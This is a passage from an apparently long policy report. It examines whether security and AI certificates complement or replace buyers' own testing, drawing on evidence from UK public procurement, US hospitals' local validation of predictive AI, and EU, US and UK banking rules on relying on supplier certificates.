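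The UK government introduced the mandate in 2014 for central contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services. The current version, *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme*, requires suppliers to renew the certificate every year of the contract. A supplier without one may instead show that it has equivalent protections. The government buying agency GCA notes that this version updates the terminology but not the policy.

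Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It also interviewed 33 holders.

The largest group of certificate holders, 35%, said they first got certified mainly because of a contractual requirement. Another 17% said a customer had required it, and only 16% mainly wanted to improve their security. On average, a third of the contracts holders had signed in the past year required the certificate.

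In the survey, 69% of holders said the scheme had made them more competitive, though this includes 26% who said it had done so only to a limited extent. Access to these contracts probably explains part of the reported benefit.

The certificate also seems to affect choices where buyers do not require it. In the survey, 61% of certificate holders said they were more likely to choose certified suppliers, compared with 23% of organisations that had never been certified. The 23% figure may be a better guide to ordinary buyers, since holders have already decided that the scheme is worth paying for. Both figures are self-reported, and the survey did not check them against purchases.

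The evaluation estimates how much time a certificate saves buyers, and no such estimate exists for AI certificates. Certificate holders who checked their suppliers' security spent an average of 264 minutes on each uncertified supplier.

| Supplier's certificate | Share of buyers who saved time | Average time saved per supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | 48% | 58 minutes (22%) |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | 59% | 84 minutes (32%) |

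This is modest displacement. Buyers still spent almost three and a half hours on a supplier with the basic certificate. They saved more time when an assessor had tested the supplier's systems, which suggests they took some account of what the certificate was based on. The figures are rough estimates from memory, and Pye Tait Consulting advises caution.

The survey recorded time in minutes but not the questions buyers asked. It therefore cannot show whether they dropped only questions the certificate covers, such as those about firewalls and updates, or also stopped asking where the supplier stores their data.

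Over half of the certificate holders interviewed said that the scheme's technical controls had prompted them to increase security checks in their supply chain. Going through certification had apparently taught them what to ask. This is evidence that certification can complement due diligence, though it comes from the buyer's own certification rather than the supplier's.

Other buyers seem to ignore the certificate. Of the certificate holders, 76% said it made proving their security to customers easier to at least a limited extent, but 18% said it made no difference. Some still received questionnaires of the same length. A large company complained that "not a single one" let certified suppliers skip the remaining questions. One medium-sized company found that certification widened the scope of customers' checks.

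Evidence that the five protections work is stronger than evidence that requiring the certificate makes supply chains more secure. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. But among certificate holders who used the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents, while 35% had not and 57% could not tell.

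The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body behind the scheme, reports 80% fewer insurance claims from certified organisations than from uncertified ones with the same policy. The certified organisations may have been more careful to begin with. Certificate holders in the survey thought it very likely that they would have adopted the protections anyway, although people tend to overestimate their own prudence.

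The second figure comes from NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. A wealth management company asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents then fell by around 80%. The account includes no comparison group, so some of the fall could have other causes, but a real effect is plausible because firms have to fix the faults an assessor finds before they can pass.

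The survey also included 53 organisations certified to the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic protections. A buyer who assumed that the broader certificate covered the simpler one's requirements would often have been wrong. Buyers could make the same mistake with ISO/IEC 42001.

### Certificates and tests in rules on AI

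FedRAMP and the Cyber Essentials mandate require evidence about security but not about the quality of an AI system's answers. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a separate memorandum, M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it and to monitor it afterwards. An agency that cannot inspect the model can test it by asking it questions and examining the answers. Because the memorandum requires tests rather than a certificate, a federal agency that buys high-impact AI as a cloud service may need both a FedRAMP authorisation and its own test results.

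British policy was less demanding. The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance focused on the skills and professional standards of AI assessors, and did not require suppliers to hold an AI certificate or share test results. A public body could therefore require a certificate covering a supplier's firewalls while leaving any requirements for the accuracy of its AI to the contract.

### The cost to small suppliers

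Mandates are harder on small firms because part of the cost is the same for every firm. Pye Tait Consulting puts the average cost of Cyber Essentials, including the necessary changes to IT systems, at £1,894 for firms with fewer than ten employees and £31,459 for those with 250 or more. At these averages, a firm with nine employees pays about £210 per employee, while one with 250 pays about £126 and larger firms pay less.

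These sums would rarely keep a serious supplier out of a government contract, but a million-dollar FedRAMP authorisation could, especially if the supplier has to spend much of the money before it has a federal customer. A start-up also needs an agency to sponsor it, and agencies have little reason to sponsor a product they have never used. The AI fast track could widen the gap between start-ups and established suppliers, since a company that can show demand from five large agencies is probably well known already.

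Defenders of shared certification reply that small suppliers gain the most from it, because they lack the staff to answer every customer's questionnaire. A security manager at Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts, told Pye Tait Consulting that a questionnaire can take up to four hours and that certification frees up this time. If a small firm values an hour of work at £40, a £1,894 certificate pays for itself after replacing 12 four-hour questionnaires. If customers drop only a quarter of their questions, the firm needs 48 customers to break even.

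The reply therefore depends on buyers adjusting their checks for certified suppliers, and the complaints about unchanged questionnaires suggest that many do not. Pye Tait Consulting recommends helping buyers make their checks more efficient when a supplier is certified. A public body could mark the questions that the certificate already covers and let certified suppliers skip them. It could also accept equivalent evidence from firms without a certificate, as the British rules allow, and use some of the time it saves to test the AI system itself.

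## Hospital purchasing: surveys, accreditation and local testing

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it on local data, but independent hospitals do so far less often than those in large groups. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. In that survey, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of readmission. According to a summary by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 61% of these hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

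### What the surveys asked

In the survey, hospitals reported whether all, most, some, few or none of their predictive models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", or answered "don't know". *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health IT office, breaks the answers down further.

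| Share of models evaluated locally | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: all or most | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy: some or few | 17% | 11% |
| Bias: all or most | 44% | 57% |
| Bias: some or few | 29% | 17% |
| Monitoring after deployment: all or most | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring after deployment: some or few | Not asked | 20% |

Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the "all or most" rows, so the other 39% probably includes hospitals that had tested only some of their models. In 2024, 82% of hospitals had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The "don't know" group is more worrying, because the person answering was typically the chief information officer.

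The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to represent hospitals of every size, region and type of owner. This weighting cannot correct for any hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little testing to report.

A hospital can also answer positively regardless of how many patients' records the test used, who ran it, or whether it took place before the hospital signed a contract. A hospital in a chain can answer "all models" if headquarters tested them at another site. The survey therefore overstates how much due diligence hospitals do before buying.

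Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The survey had a 55% response rate. The most common use was drafting clinical notes from recordings of consultations. The paper does not cover which hospitals test their AI, so the 2024 figures appear to be the latest on local testing, and they cover only predictive models.

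The American Hospital Association (2026) asks about local testing of generative AI in its 2026 questionnaire. It gives "usefulness of generated text" as an example of accuracy, which is a much looser standard than the share of sepsis cases a predictive model catches. A hospital could answer yes because its doctors liked the AI-written notes, even if nobody had counted the symptoms the AI made up.

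### Which hospitals test

Chang and colleagues found large differences between hospitals in 2024. The table shows the percentage of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their predictive models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
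| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Records software from the market leader | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Records software from another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and those in a health system widened from 2023 to 2024. The share of system hospitals that tested most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%. Part of the gap may reflect the survey question's wording, since only a system hospital can count a test done elsewhere in its system.

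Nong and colleagues found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them, which makes sense because they have the expertise to do so. Hospitals were also more likely to test if they used models to predict inpatients' risks than if they used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly see administrative AI as less risky, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

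A survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book found a similar pattern. Small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality and safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large systems (Advisory Board, 2025). Four in five leaders said it was hard to verify vendors' claims without formal governance. The sample is small and the firm sells research to this market, so these are rough figures.

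Generative AI probably makes hospitals more dependent on outside evidence. In 2025, 55% of hospitals with predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, but only 29% of those with generative AI had done so, and 85% used third-party generative tools. Critical access hospitals were about 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found no clear difference for generative AI. Small hospitals are therefore adopting tools they did not build and may struggle to test.

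### Why results change from one hospital to another

The same tool's alerts can be right about half the time in one hospital and rarely in another. Suppose a sepsis tool catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% are correct. If only 20 of every 1,000 develop it, the tool raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are correct. Nurses in the second hospital may soon start to ignore the tool's alerts.

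Error rates can also change. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* gives the example of a tool developed with data from mainly young, healthy patients, which may do worse with older ones. A different scanner can produce images unlike those in the training data. Workflow also affects error rates because many models use data that staff record. If one ward takes blood pressure every hour and another every six hours, the same model will detect a patient's decline much later on the second ward.

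The classic case is the sepsis model that Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital records software, supplied to hundreds of hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

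They also calculated the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but the value in Michigan was 0.63.

Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That may be a fair defence of the product, but it also means a hospital could not rely on the published figures without doing work of its own. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and began to recommend training it on each hospital's data. The 2021 results therefore don't show how well the present version works.

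Epic's sepsis model is a poor example of the risks of relying on certificates, though it is sometimes used as one. Epic's records software held a federal certificate, but the certificate did not cover the sepsis model's accuracy, and there is no evidence that hospitals skipped tests because of the certificate. They may simply have trusted a vendor they already used.

### What the product signals examine

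FDA clearance is permission to sell a medical device, but buyers can use it much like a product-level certificate. Most AI devices reach the market through the "510(k)" route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA reviews the product's intended use and evidence of its performance, often from tests on past scans that the maker collected. Clearance gives a hospital better evidence of accuracy than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, but the maker's scans may come from patients very different from the hospital's own.

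Scan-reading tools need FDA clearance before they can be sold, so clearance does little to help a hospital choose between them. A lack of clearance doesn't necessarily indicate a problem either, because the law exempts purely administrative tools and some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Many of the models inside records systems therefore never go through FDA review. A hospital that tested only uncleared tools would sensibly focus on the less regulated ones, but it could miss a cleared tool that fails on the hospital's own scanner.

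The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes along with the device, which lets the maker release the updates in the plan without a new application. A hospital should ask for the plan and test the device again after any update that could affect results. The rules for generative AI are less settled. On 19 October 2026, the American Hospital Association sent the FDA recommendations on possible frameworks for regulating medical devices that use it, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

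US hospitals can lose Medicare income if they don't use certified records software, so nearly all of them have it. The tests for this health IT certification check functions such as exchanging records, and prosecutors accused one vendor, eClinicalWorks, of cheating to pass them. Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has also required vendors of certified software to disclose facts about the predictive tools they supply. The rule lists 31 items, including the intended use, the training data and the results of any outside validation, but sets no minimum accuracy.

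This disclosure rule is a good example of a certificate designed as a complement. If a hospital learns from the disclosure that a model's training data included few patients over 80, it knows to test that group first. In December 2025, however, the health department proposed abolishing the disclosure requirements as part of a wider deregulation, so a hospital should check which duties still bind its vendor. The 2026 hospital survey includes a question about the share of their tools for which hospitals have this kind of information, and the answers could show whether disclosures reach buyers.

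HITRUST, an American organisation whose security certificates are common in healthcare, introduced a certification for the security of AI systems in late 2024. It adds as many as 44 AI requirements to HITRUST's ordinary security assessment. An outside assessor tests the controls and HITRUST reviews the results. A hospital could reasonably use the certificate to shorten its security questionnaire, but the certification doesn't assess clinical accuracy, so a certified tool could still miss two-thirds of sepsis cases.

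### Certificates for the hospital

Some newer schemes certify the buyer instead of the product. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published joint guidance in September 2025. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they evaluated bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. It also advises hospitals to agree in the contract who will monitor the tool, and to check administrative tools less often than those that influence clinical decisions.

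The Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification for healthcare organisations in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. CHAI's playbooks give hospitals a framework for meeting the standards. The programme does not certify AI products or, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), evaluate particular uses of them.

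Such a scheme could require the testing that a product certificate might displace. If a hospital had to show an assessor its validation results for each clinical tool, it could no longer use a vendor's certificate as an excuse to skip that testing. It would also have a reason to reject vendors that refuse to share performance data. The effect would depend largely on what assessors ask to see, since a hospital could have an excellent written procedure for local validation but have followed it for only two tools out of twenty.

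The guidance gives hospitals a lot of discretion. It recommends checks for bias "when possible" and allows the vendor to supply the monitoring, for example through a dashboard. Vendor monitoring is practical for a hospital with no data scientists, but it means the vendor reports on its own product.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to be certified. Its press release describes processes for assessing bias and monitoring performance, but does not mention how many tools it has tested or whether it has withdrawn any. A network this large probably tested many of its tools before it was certified, so its certificate is weak evidence that the scheme increases testing.

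The effect would be greater if independent hospitals applied for certification. Joint Commission leaders said they had designed the programme for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). That range makes the standard hard to set, because requirements that a clinic with one IT employee can meet may be easy for a hospital with fifty.

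The American College of Radiology has launched an accreditation programme that will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Because the programme covers one specialty, its assessors could ask more precise questions, such as how many brain bleeds a tool missed last quarter.

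| Signal | What it covers | What it examines | Does it address testing by the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Product | Safety and performance for a stated use | No |
| US health IT certification | Product | Functions of records software and, under HTI-1, disclosure about predictive tools | No, but disclosure can guide it |
| HITRUST AI certification | AI system | Security controls | No |
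| Joint Commission certification | Hospital | Governance, data, bias, monitoring, training | Yes, through validation and monitoring processes |
| American College of Radiology accreditation | Radiology facility | Governance, deployment, monitoring | Yes, through monitoring |

### National approval and local checks in the NHS

Local contracting and rollout were slow in the NHS chest-imaging programme, even though suppliers had national approval. Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) reports that contracts were four to ten months late. By June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been in place, 23 of the 66 hospital trusts were still not using the AI tools in clinical practice.

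It seems a better certificate would have done little to shorten this delay. Staff with heavy workloads had to find time for the project, and hospitals had to connect the tools to old and varied IT systems. A certificate might have answered some of the questions on the trusts' governance forms, but it could not have given radiologists more time or upgraded the imaging archives.

Ramsay and colleagues did not measure whether national approval shortened local checks. All the networks they studied bought from approved suppliers, so there was no comparison group. The framework may have spared each network from checking every supplier's regulatory status, and procurement could have taken even longer without it. But the approvals did not replace local checks, since the hospitals still tested the tools before clinicians relied on them.

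A related evaluation, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, suggests allowing more time for procurement and preparation, or adding staff to speed them up. A hospital under pressure to finish may be tempted to drop the local test instead, and a certificate would make that decision easier to defend.

### Small hospitals and the case for relying on a certificate

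Small hospitals have a good reason to want someone else's test results, because they have too few patients to measure a tool's accuracy well. Suppose a tool really catches 80% of sepsis cases. A hospital that tests it on n past cases will get an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

The margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 2,000 cases, but about 18 points with 20, which may be all that a small rural hospital has from the past year. More staff would not help, because the hospital has no other cases to test. A certifier that pooled cases from 50 such hospitals would have 1,000 cases and a margin of 2.5 points. If the certifier included that result in the certificate, the hospital would have information it could not produce alone.

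But a small test can still detect a large failure. Suppose the hospital runs the tool on its 20 past cases and rejects it if it catches ten or fewer. A tool that really catches 80% of cases would fail this test only about 0.3% of the time. One that catches 33%, as Epic's did in Michigan, would fail more than 95% of the time. The test is poor at detecting smaller problems, so a tool that catches 60% would pass about three times in four.

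The hospital should therefore use the certificate and the local test for different purposes. Pooled results show how well the tool works on average, while the 20 cases show whether there is a serious local problem, such as a mismatch between the tool and the way nurses enter data. A hospital that skips the small test because the tool is certified saves perhaps a few days of work but loses its best protection against a serious failure. None of the three product signals in the table requires pooled results, so for now small hospitals may have to get them from published studies or from larger hospitals that use the same tool.

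AI certificates were very rare in 2024, so they cannot explain why only 41% of independent hospitals had tested most of their models. For many of these hospitals, as for cities that do not test AI, the main danger is that a certificate discourages them from starting to test. Hospitals in large systems do much more testing, which suggests that certificates could do the most harm there if managers cut testing because of them.

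### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared how often hospitals test certified and uncertified AI products. The 2026 hospital survey nearly allows this comparison because it covers whether hospitals routinely use particular tools, including algorithms that flag brain bleeds on CT scans and scores that predict falls. Scan-reading tools of this kind normally need FDA permission, while many fall scores inside records software do not. But the survey records only the share of all a hospital's models that were tested, so researchers can't tell whether the tested models were the cleared ones. Its AI section has no questions about certificates.

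The association could fix this by asking hospitals whether each tool is certified and whether they tested it before routine use. Researchers could then compare tools within the same hospital, which would remove the effect of the hospital's wealth. They would still need to account for the type of tool, because a hospital may test a brain-bleed detector more carefully than a scheduling assistant, regardless of certification.

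A better comparison would follow one tool before and after certification, alongside a similar uncertified tool. Suppose 70% of hospitals that bought the first tool before certification tested it locally, compared with 55% of those that bought it afterwards, while local testing of the uncertified tool fell from 70% to 65% over the same period. Certification's estimated effect would be a drop of 10 percentage points, (55 − 70) − (65 − 70). This estimate assumes that, without certification, testing rates for the two tools would have followed the same trend and the tools would have attracted similar hospitals.

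## Bank purchasing: supervisory limits on relying on certificates

EU law allows banks to use certificates as evidence about technology suppliers but forbids them to rely on certificates alone over time, at least for the most important services. This limits the use of certificates in place of due diligence more directly than any of the American or British rules for hospitals and public bodies. US banking guidance leaves more to each bank's judgement, and the current guidance on testing models does not cover generative AI.

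### Which EU rules cover an AI purchase

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the IT services that banks and other financial firms buy, which would normally include an AI tool that a bank subscribes to. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) adds detailed rules for services that support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Credit scoring would usually qualify.

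The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidelines for banks and their supervisors, has its own rules on certificates. Its 2019 outsourcing guidelines cover IT and other services. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), a law firm note, the EBA published replacement guidelines on 18 September 2026 that leave IT services to DORA, but had not yet set a date for them to take effect.

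For some purchases, it is unclear which of the two sets of rules applies. If a bank hires a debt-collection firm whose AI agent phones customers, the bank has to decide whether the IT part of the service is large enough for DORA to apply. That decision may hardly affect how the bank can use a certificate, because the conditions in the EBA's *Draft Consultation Paper on the Guidelines on Sound Management of Third-Party Risk* (2025) are almost the same as DORA's.

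### Before and after the contract

Before signing a contract, a bank must assess the supplier's expertise, resources, security standards and internal controls. The DORA rules list five kinds of evidence a bank can use to assess the supplier's performance: audits by the bank or on its behalf, independent audit reports that the supplier commissions, reports by the supplier's internal auditors, certificates, and other relevant information. The bank must use more than one kind "where appropriate".

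Supervisory rules are a fairly weak limit on certificates replacing technical due diligence. A bank can collect a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but neither measures how often the AI system is wrong. The rules do not require the bank to run the system on its own data before it signs.

The stricter limit applies to audits and tests under the contract, where a bank "shall not over time rely solely on" certificates or audit reports from the supplier. In *Guidelines on outsourcing*, a presentation on the EBA's guidelines, Rummel (2019) explains that the same phrase means the bank must carry out its own audit or appoint its own external auditor. Neither the EBA's draft nor the DORA rules specify how long "over time" is. A bank with a five-year contract might rely on certificates for two years and send auditors in the third, by which time the supplier could have replaced the AI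 model several times.

A bank remains responsible to its supervisors and clients whatever its contracts say and whatever certificates its supplier holds, so it cannot pass that responsibility to the certifier. In the economic models of crowding out, a buyer has less reason to inspect if a certificate shifts its losses to someone else, and this rule blocks one way of shifting them.

### Eight conditions for using a certificate

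For services that support critical or important functions, the DORA rules allow a bank to use certificates and supplier audit reports only if it meets eight conditions. The table gives invented examples of how a bank buying an AI credit-scoring tool could fail to meet each condition.

| Condition | How the bank could fail it |
|---|---|
| The bank is satisfied with the audit plan | The plan leaves out the team that trains the credit model |
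| The scope covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified | The certificate covers the seller's chatbot but not its credit model |
| The bank assesses the content thoroughly and checks that it is not obsolete | The report covers a period before the seller changed the model |
| Future versions will also cover the key systems and controls | The seller drops the product from the scope at renewal |
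| The bank is satisfied with the auditor's aptitude | The auditor knows network security but has never examined a credit model |
| The audit follows recognised standards and tests whether key controls work | The seller offers a SOC 2 Type I report, which covers only the controls' design |
| The bank may ask for changes to the scope | The contract does not mention scope |
| The bank may carry out its own audits and does so at the agreed frequency | The bank has the right but never uses it |

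Meeting these conditions takes a fair amount of work on each certificate, because the bank must first decide for itself which systems and controls matter and then compare its list with the scope statement. Under these rules, a certificate is closer to a complement to the bank's own due diligence than a replacement for it, because the bank can use it to find what the auditors left out.

The content condition is difficult to meet with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone, because the certificate contains little more than the names of the organisation and the standard, and the scope. The bank would also need the audit report or the statement of applicability, which the seller may treat as confidential. A SOC 2 Type II report gives the bank more to assess.

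The EBA's draft gives more detail about auditors, including rotation of the certifying company, the auditor's qualifications and expertise, and whether someone has repeated or verified the work in the audit file. Out-Law, a legal news service, reads the references to rotation and repeated work as a sign that the regulator wants auditors to stay independent. For technically complex services, the EBA also expects the bank's own staff to have the skills to review a certificate.

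The EBA's draft would have the bank keep the right to audit a supplier individually. The European Commission's DORA rules also require the bank to use its audit rights as often as agreed. This could matter, because suppliers have little reason to fear an audit if banks never use the right. But the bank negotiates the frequency with the supplier, and a small bank buying from a very large cloud company may have to accept infrequent audits.

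### Shared audits and the accuracy gap

Both sets of rules also allow pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier examine it together. Ten banks that would each spend €100,000 on much the same audit could instead spend €10,000 each, plus the cost of organising it. Like a certificate, a pooled audit avoids duplicated work, but the auditor works for the buyers and can examine the questions they choose. The EBA expects each bank to be sufficiently involved in planning, performing and reporting the audit, which should discourage banks from paying their share and ignoring the result.

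DORA also allows pooled technical tests, including simulated attacks on a supplier's systems. Banks could test AI in the same way. For example, ten banks could jointly test a credit model on anonymised loans from all ten, which would give a better estimate of its performance for rare groups of borrowers than any one bank could make. Each bank would still need to check the results for its own customers.

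None of the eight conditions concerns an AI system's error rate. A bank could include a test of the model's accuracy among the key controls, but the rules do not require it. Separate rules on monitoring require performance indicators in the contract. A bank could choose the share of good borrowers that the model recognises or the percentage of time the service is online. Uptime is much easier to measure and agree on, so a bank may comply with the DORA rules on certificates and still know little about the quality of the system's decisions.

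A certificate for a single AI use would meet the scope condition more easily than one for a management system. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes the RAI Institute's pilot of this approach at the Canadian lender ATB Financial. The pilot examined AI use at a willing lender and did not follow a purchase, so it offers no evidence on whether a bank would test a vendor's certified system less, or whether a supervisor would accept such a certificate as part of the bank's evidence.

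### American guidance on suppliers and models

The three federal banking agencies do not forbid sole reliance on certificates. In *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), they write that a bank's use of third parties "does not remove the need for sound risk management". They suggest that banks consider SOC reports and certificates where relevant, and check whether the scope and results fit the service or point to a need for more scrutiny. This advice is sensible and treats a certificate as a complement to other checks. But it lacks the force of the DORA rules, so a bank that reads a SOC 2 report and decides that is enough has not clearly done anything wrong.

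Guidance on models is more useful for AI because it concerns whether the outputs are right. The main document was SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance describes validating vendor products as an important element of managing model risk. It acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but the agencies still expect banks to understand a product's design, development data and performance.

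To validate a model, the bank assesses whether its design makes sense, compares its outputs with what happened, and monitors whether it still works as customers and markets change. Validation generally takes place before the model is first used. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the agencies recommend extra controls, such as limits on how the bank uses the model.

Comparison with actual outcomes can reveal problems that no management-system audit would find. Suppose a bank uses a vendor's model to approve 2,000 loans, and the model predicts that 2% of the borrowers, or 40, will default within a year. If defaults are independent of each other, the standard deviation is:

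√(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3

If 70 borrowers default, that is almost five standard deviations above the prediction, so bad luck with individual borrowers cannot explain it. A recession might explain it, because it makes many people default at once, so the bank would have to check whether other models failed in the same period. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could confirm, without seeing this bank's loans, that the vendor has a procedure for comparing predicted with actual defaults.

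The validation can be done "either by internal or outside parties", so a bank could hire someone else to do it. A product-level certificate based on real tests might supply part of the evidence about the design and past performance, but not the comparison with the bank's own outcomes, which don't exist until the bank has used the model.

### Who and what the model guidance leaves out

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them through their own risk management. It describes in some detail how to validate statistical credit models, which banks have used for decades, but not how to validate an agent that answers customers' questions or issues refunds.

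Agents are also the products that AIUC-1 certifies. A bank's validation team that has no official method for testing an agent may welcome a certificate from someone who has a method. The certificate could be useful, since the alternative might be no security test at all. But it could also become the accepted way to show that the bank has examined the agent before anyone has worked out what a good examination should include. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so the lack of an official method may be temporary.

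The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and generally exclude smaller ones, unless they depend heavily on complex models. This is reasonable for a local bank with two simple models, but a small bank that buys AI can use the same complex product as a large one. In the American hospital surveys, independent hospitals tested their AI much less than those in large systems. Small banks probably have a similar shortage of specialists, so they are the most likely to depend on a vendor's certificate, even though supervisors expect the least from them.

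Even for large banks, the guidance is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve writes that failure to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank that skipped validation because a vendor had a certificate would therefore face supervisory action mainly if it also engaged in unsafe practices or broke the law. Defenders of this approach can point out that fixed requirements often produce paperwork, and that a bank knows better than its supervisor which models matter. But supervisors may not discover that a bank has substituted a certificate for validation until the substitution has caused a loss.

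### British rules

Britain's rules fall between the two. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, allows them to use certificates for important outsourcing contracts. In *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021), it tells banks to assess whether the information in the certificates is adequate and not to assume that having a certificate is sufficient evidence.

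In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the PRA expects banks to satisfy themselves that vendors' models have been validated as strictly as their own. Banks must also validate their own use of each model and monitor its results. The principles apply to banks, mostly large ones, that have permission to calculate capital requirements with internal models. Unlike the American guidance, they make no exception for generative AI.

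British regulators have also had to consider whether their own oversight could displace banks' checks, since a bank might reasonably think that a cloud company supervised by the Bank of England needs less examination. Under a scheme for "critical third parties", the government can designate suppliers on which much of the financial system depends, and the regulators then oversee those suppliers directly. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators said when they proposed the rules in December 2023 that these would "complement but not blur, eliminate, or reduce" the responsibility of banks and their managers. The final rules, in force since January 2025, forbid a designated supplier to suggest that the regulators have endorsed it, so an AI company on the list could not use its designation in advertising as others use a certificate.

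### What banks do in practice

No supervisor appears to have published figures on how often banks test certified AI products less than uncertified ones. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has published broader findings about outsourcing. In *Rise in outsourcing calls for attention* (2024), it reported that more than 10% of these banks' contracts for critical functions did not comply with the rules, and that the banks had not audited 60% of the non-compliant contracts in the previous three years.

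The ECB's figures come from before DORA applied, and they don't show why banks failed to audit. Some banks may have relied on a certificate, while others may have lacked staff or been refused access. The figures do show that a rule in favour of audits does not ensure that banks carry them out, even when the banks are large and closely supervised.

Banks' limited knowledge of the AI they buy is probably a bigger obstacle to good use of certificates. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, including banks and insurers. Three-quarters already used AI, and a third of the uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. While 34% of the firms said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, 46% said they only partly understood them, largely because of third-party models.

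These answers are self-assessments, so firms' true understanding may be lower. A bank that only partly understands a credit model will struggle to list its key systems and controls, and cannot then check whether a certificate covers them. The bank might decide that it needs more expertise, or it might accept the auditor's list as its own, in which case every certificate will appear to cover all the key systems and controls.

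The survey also found a concentrated market, with the three most common model suppliers making up 44% of all the suppliers that firms named. When many banks buy from one company, a certificate or a pooled audit saves more duplicated work, but an error in either also affects more banks at once.

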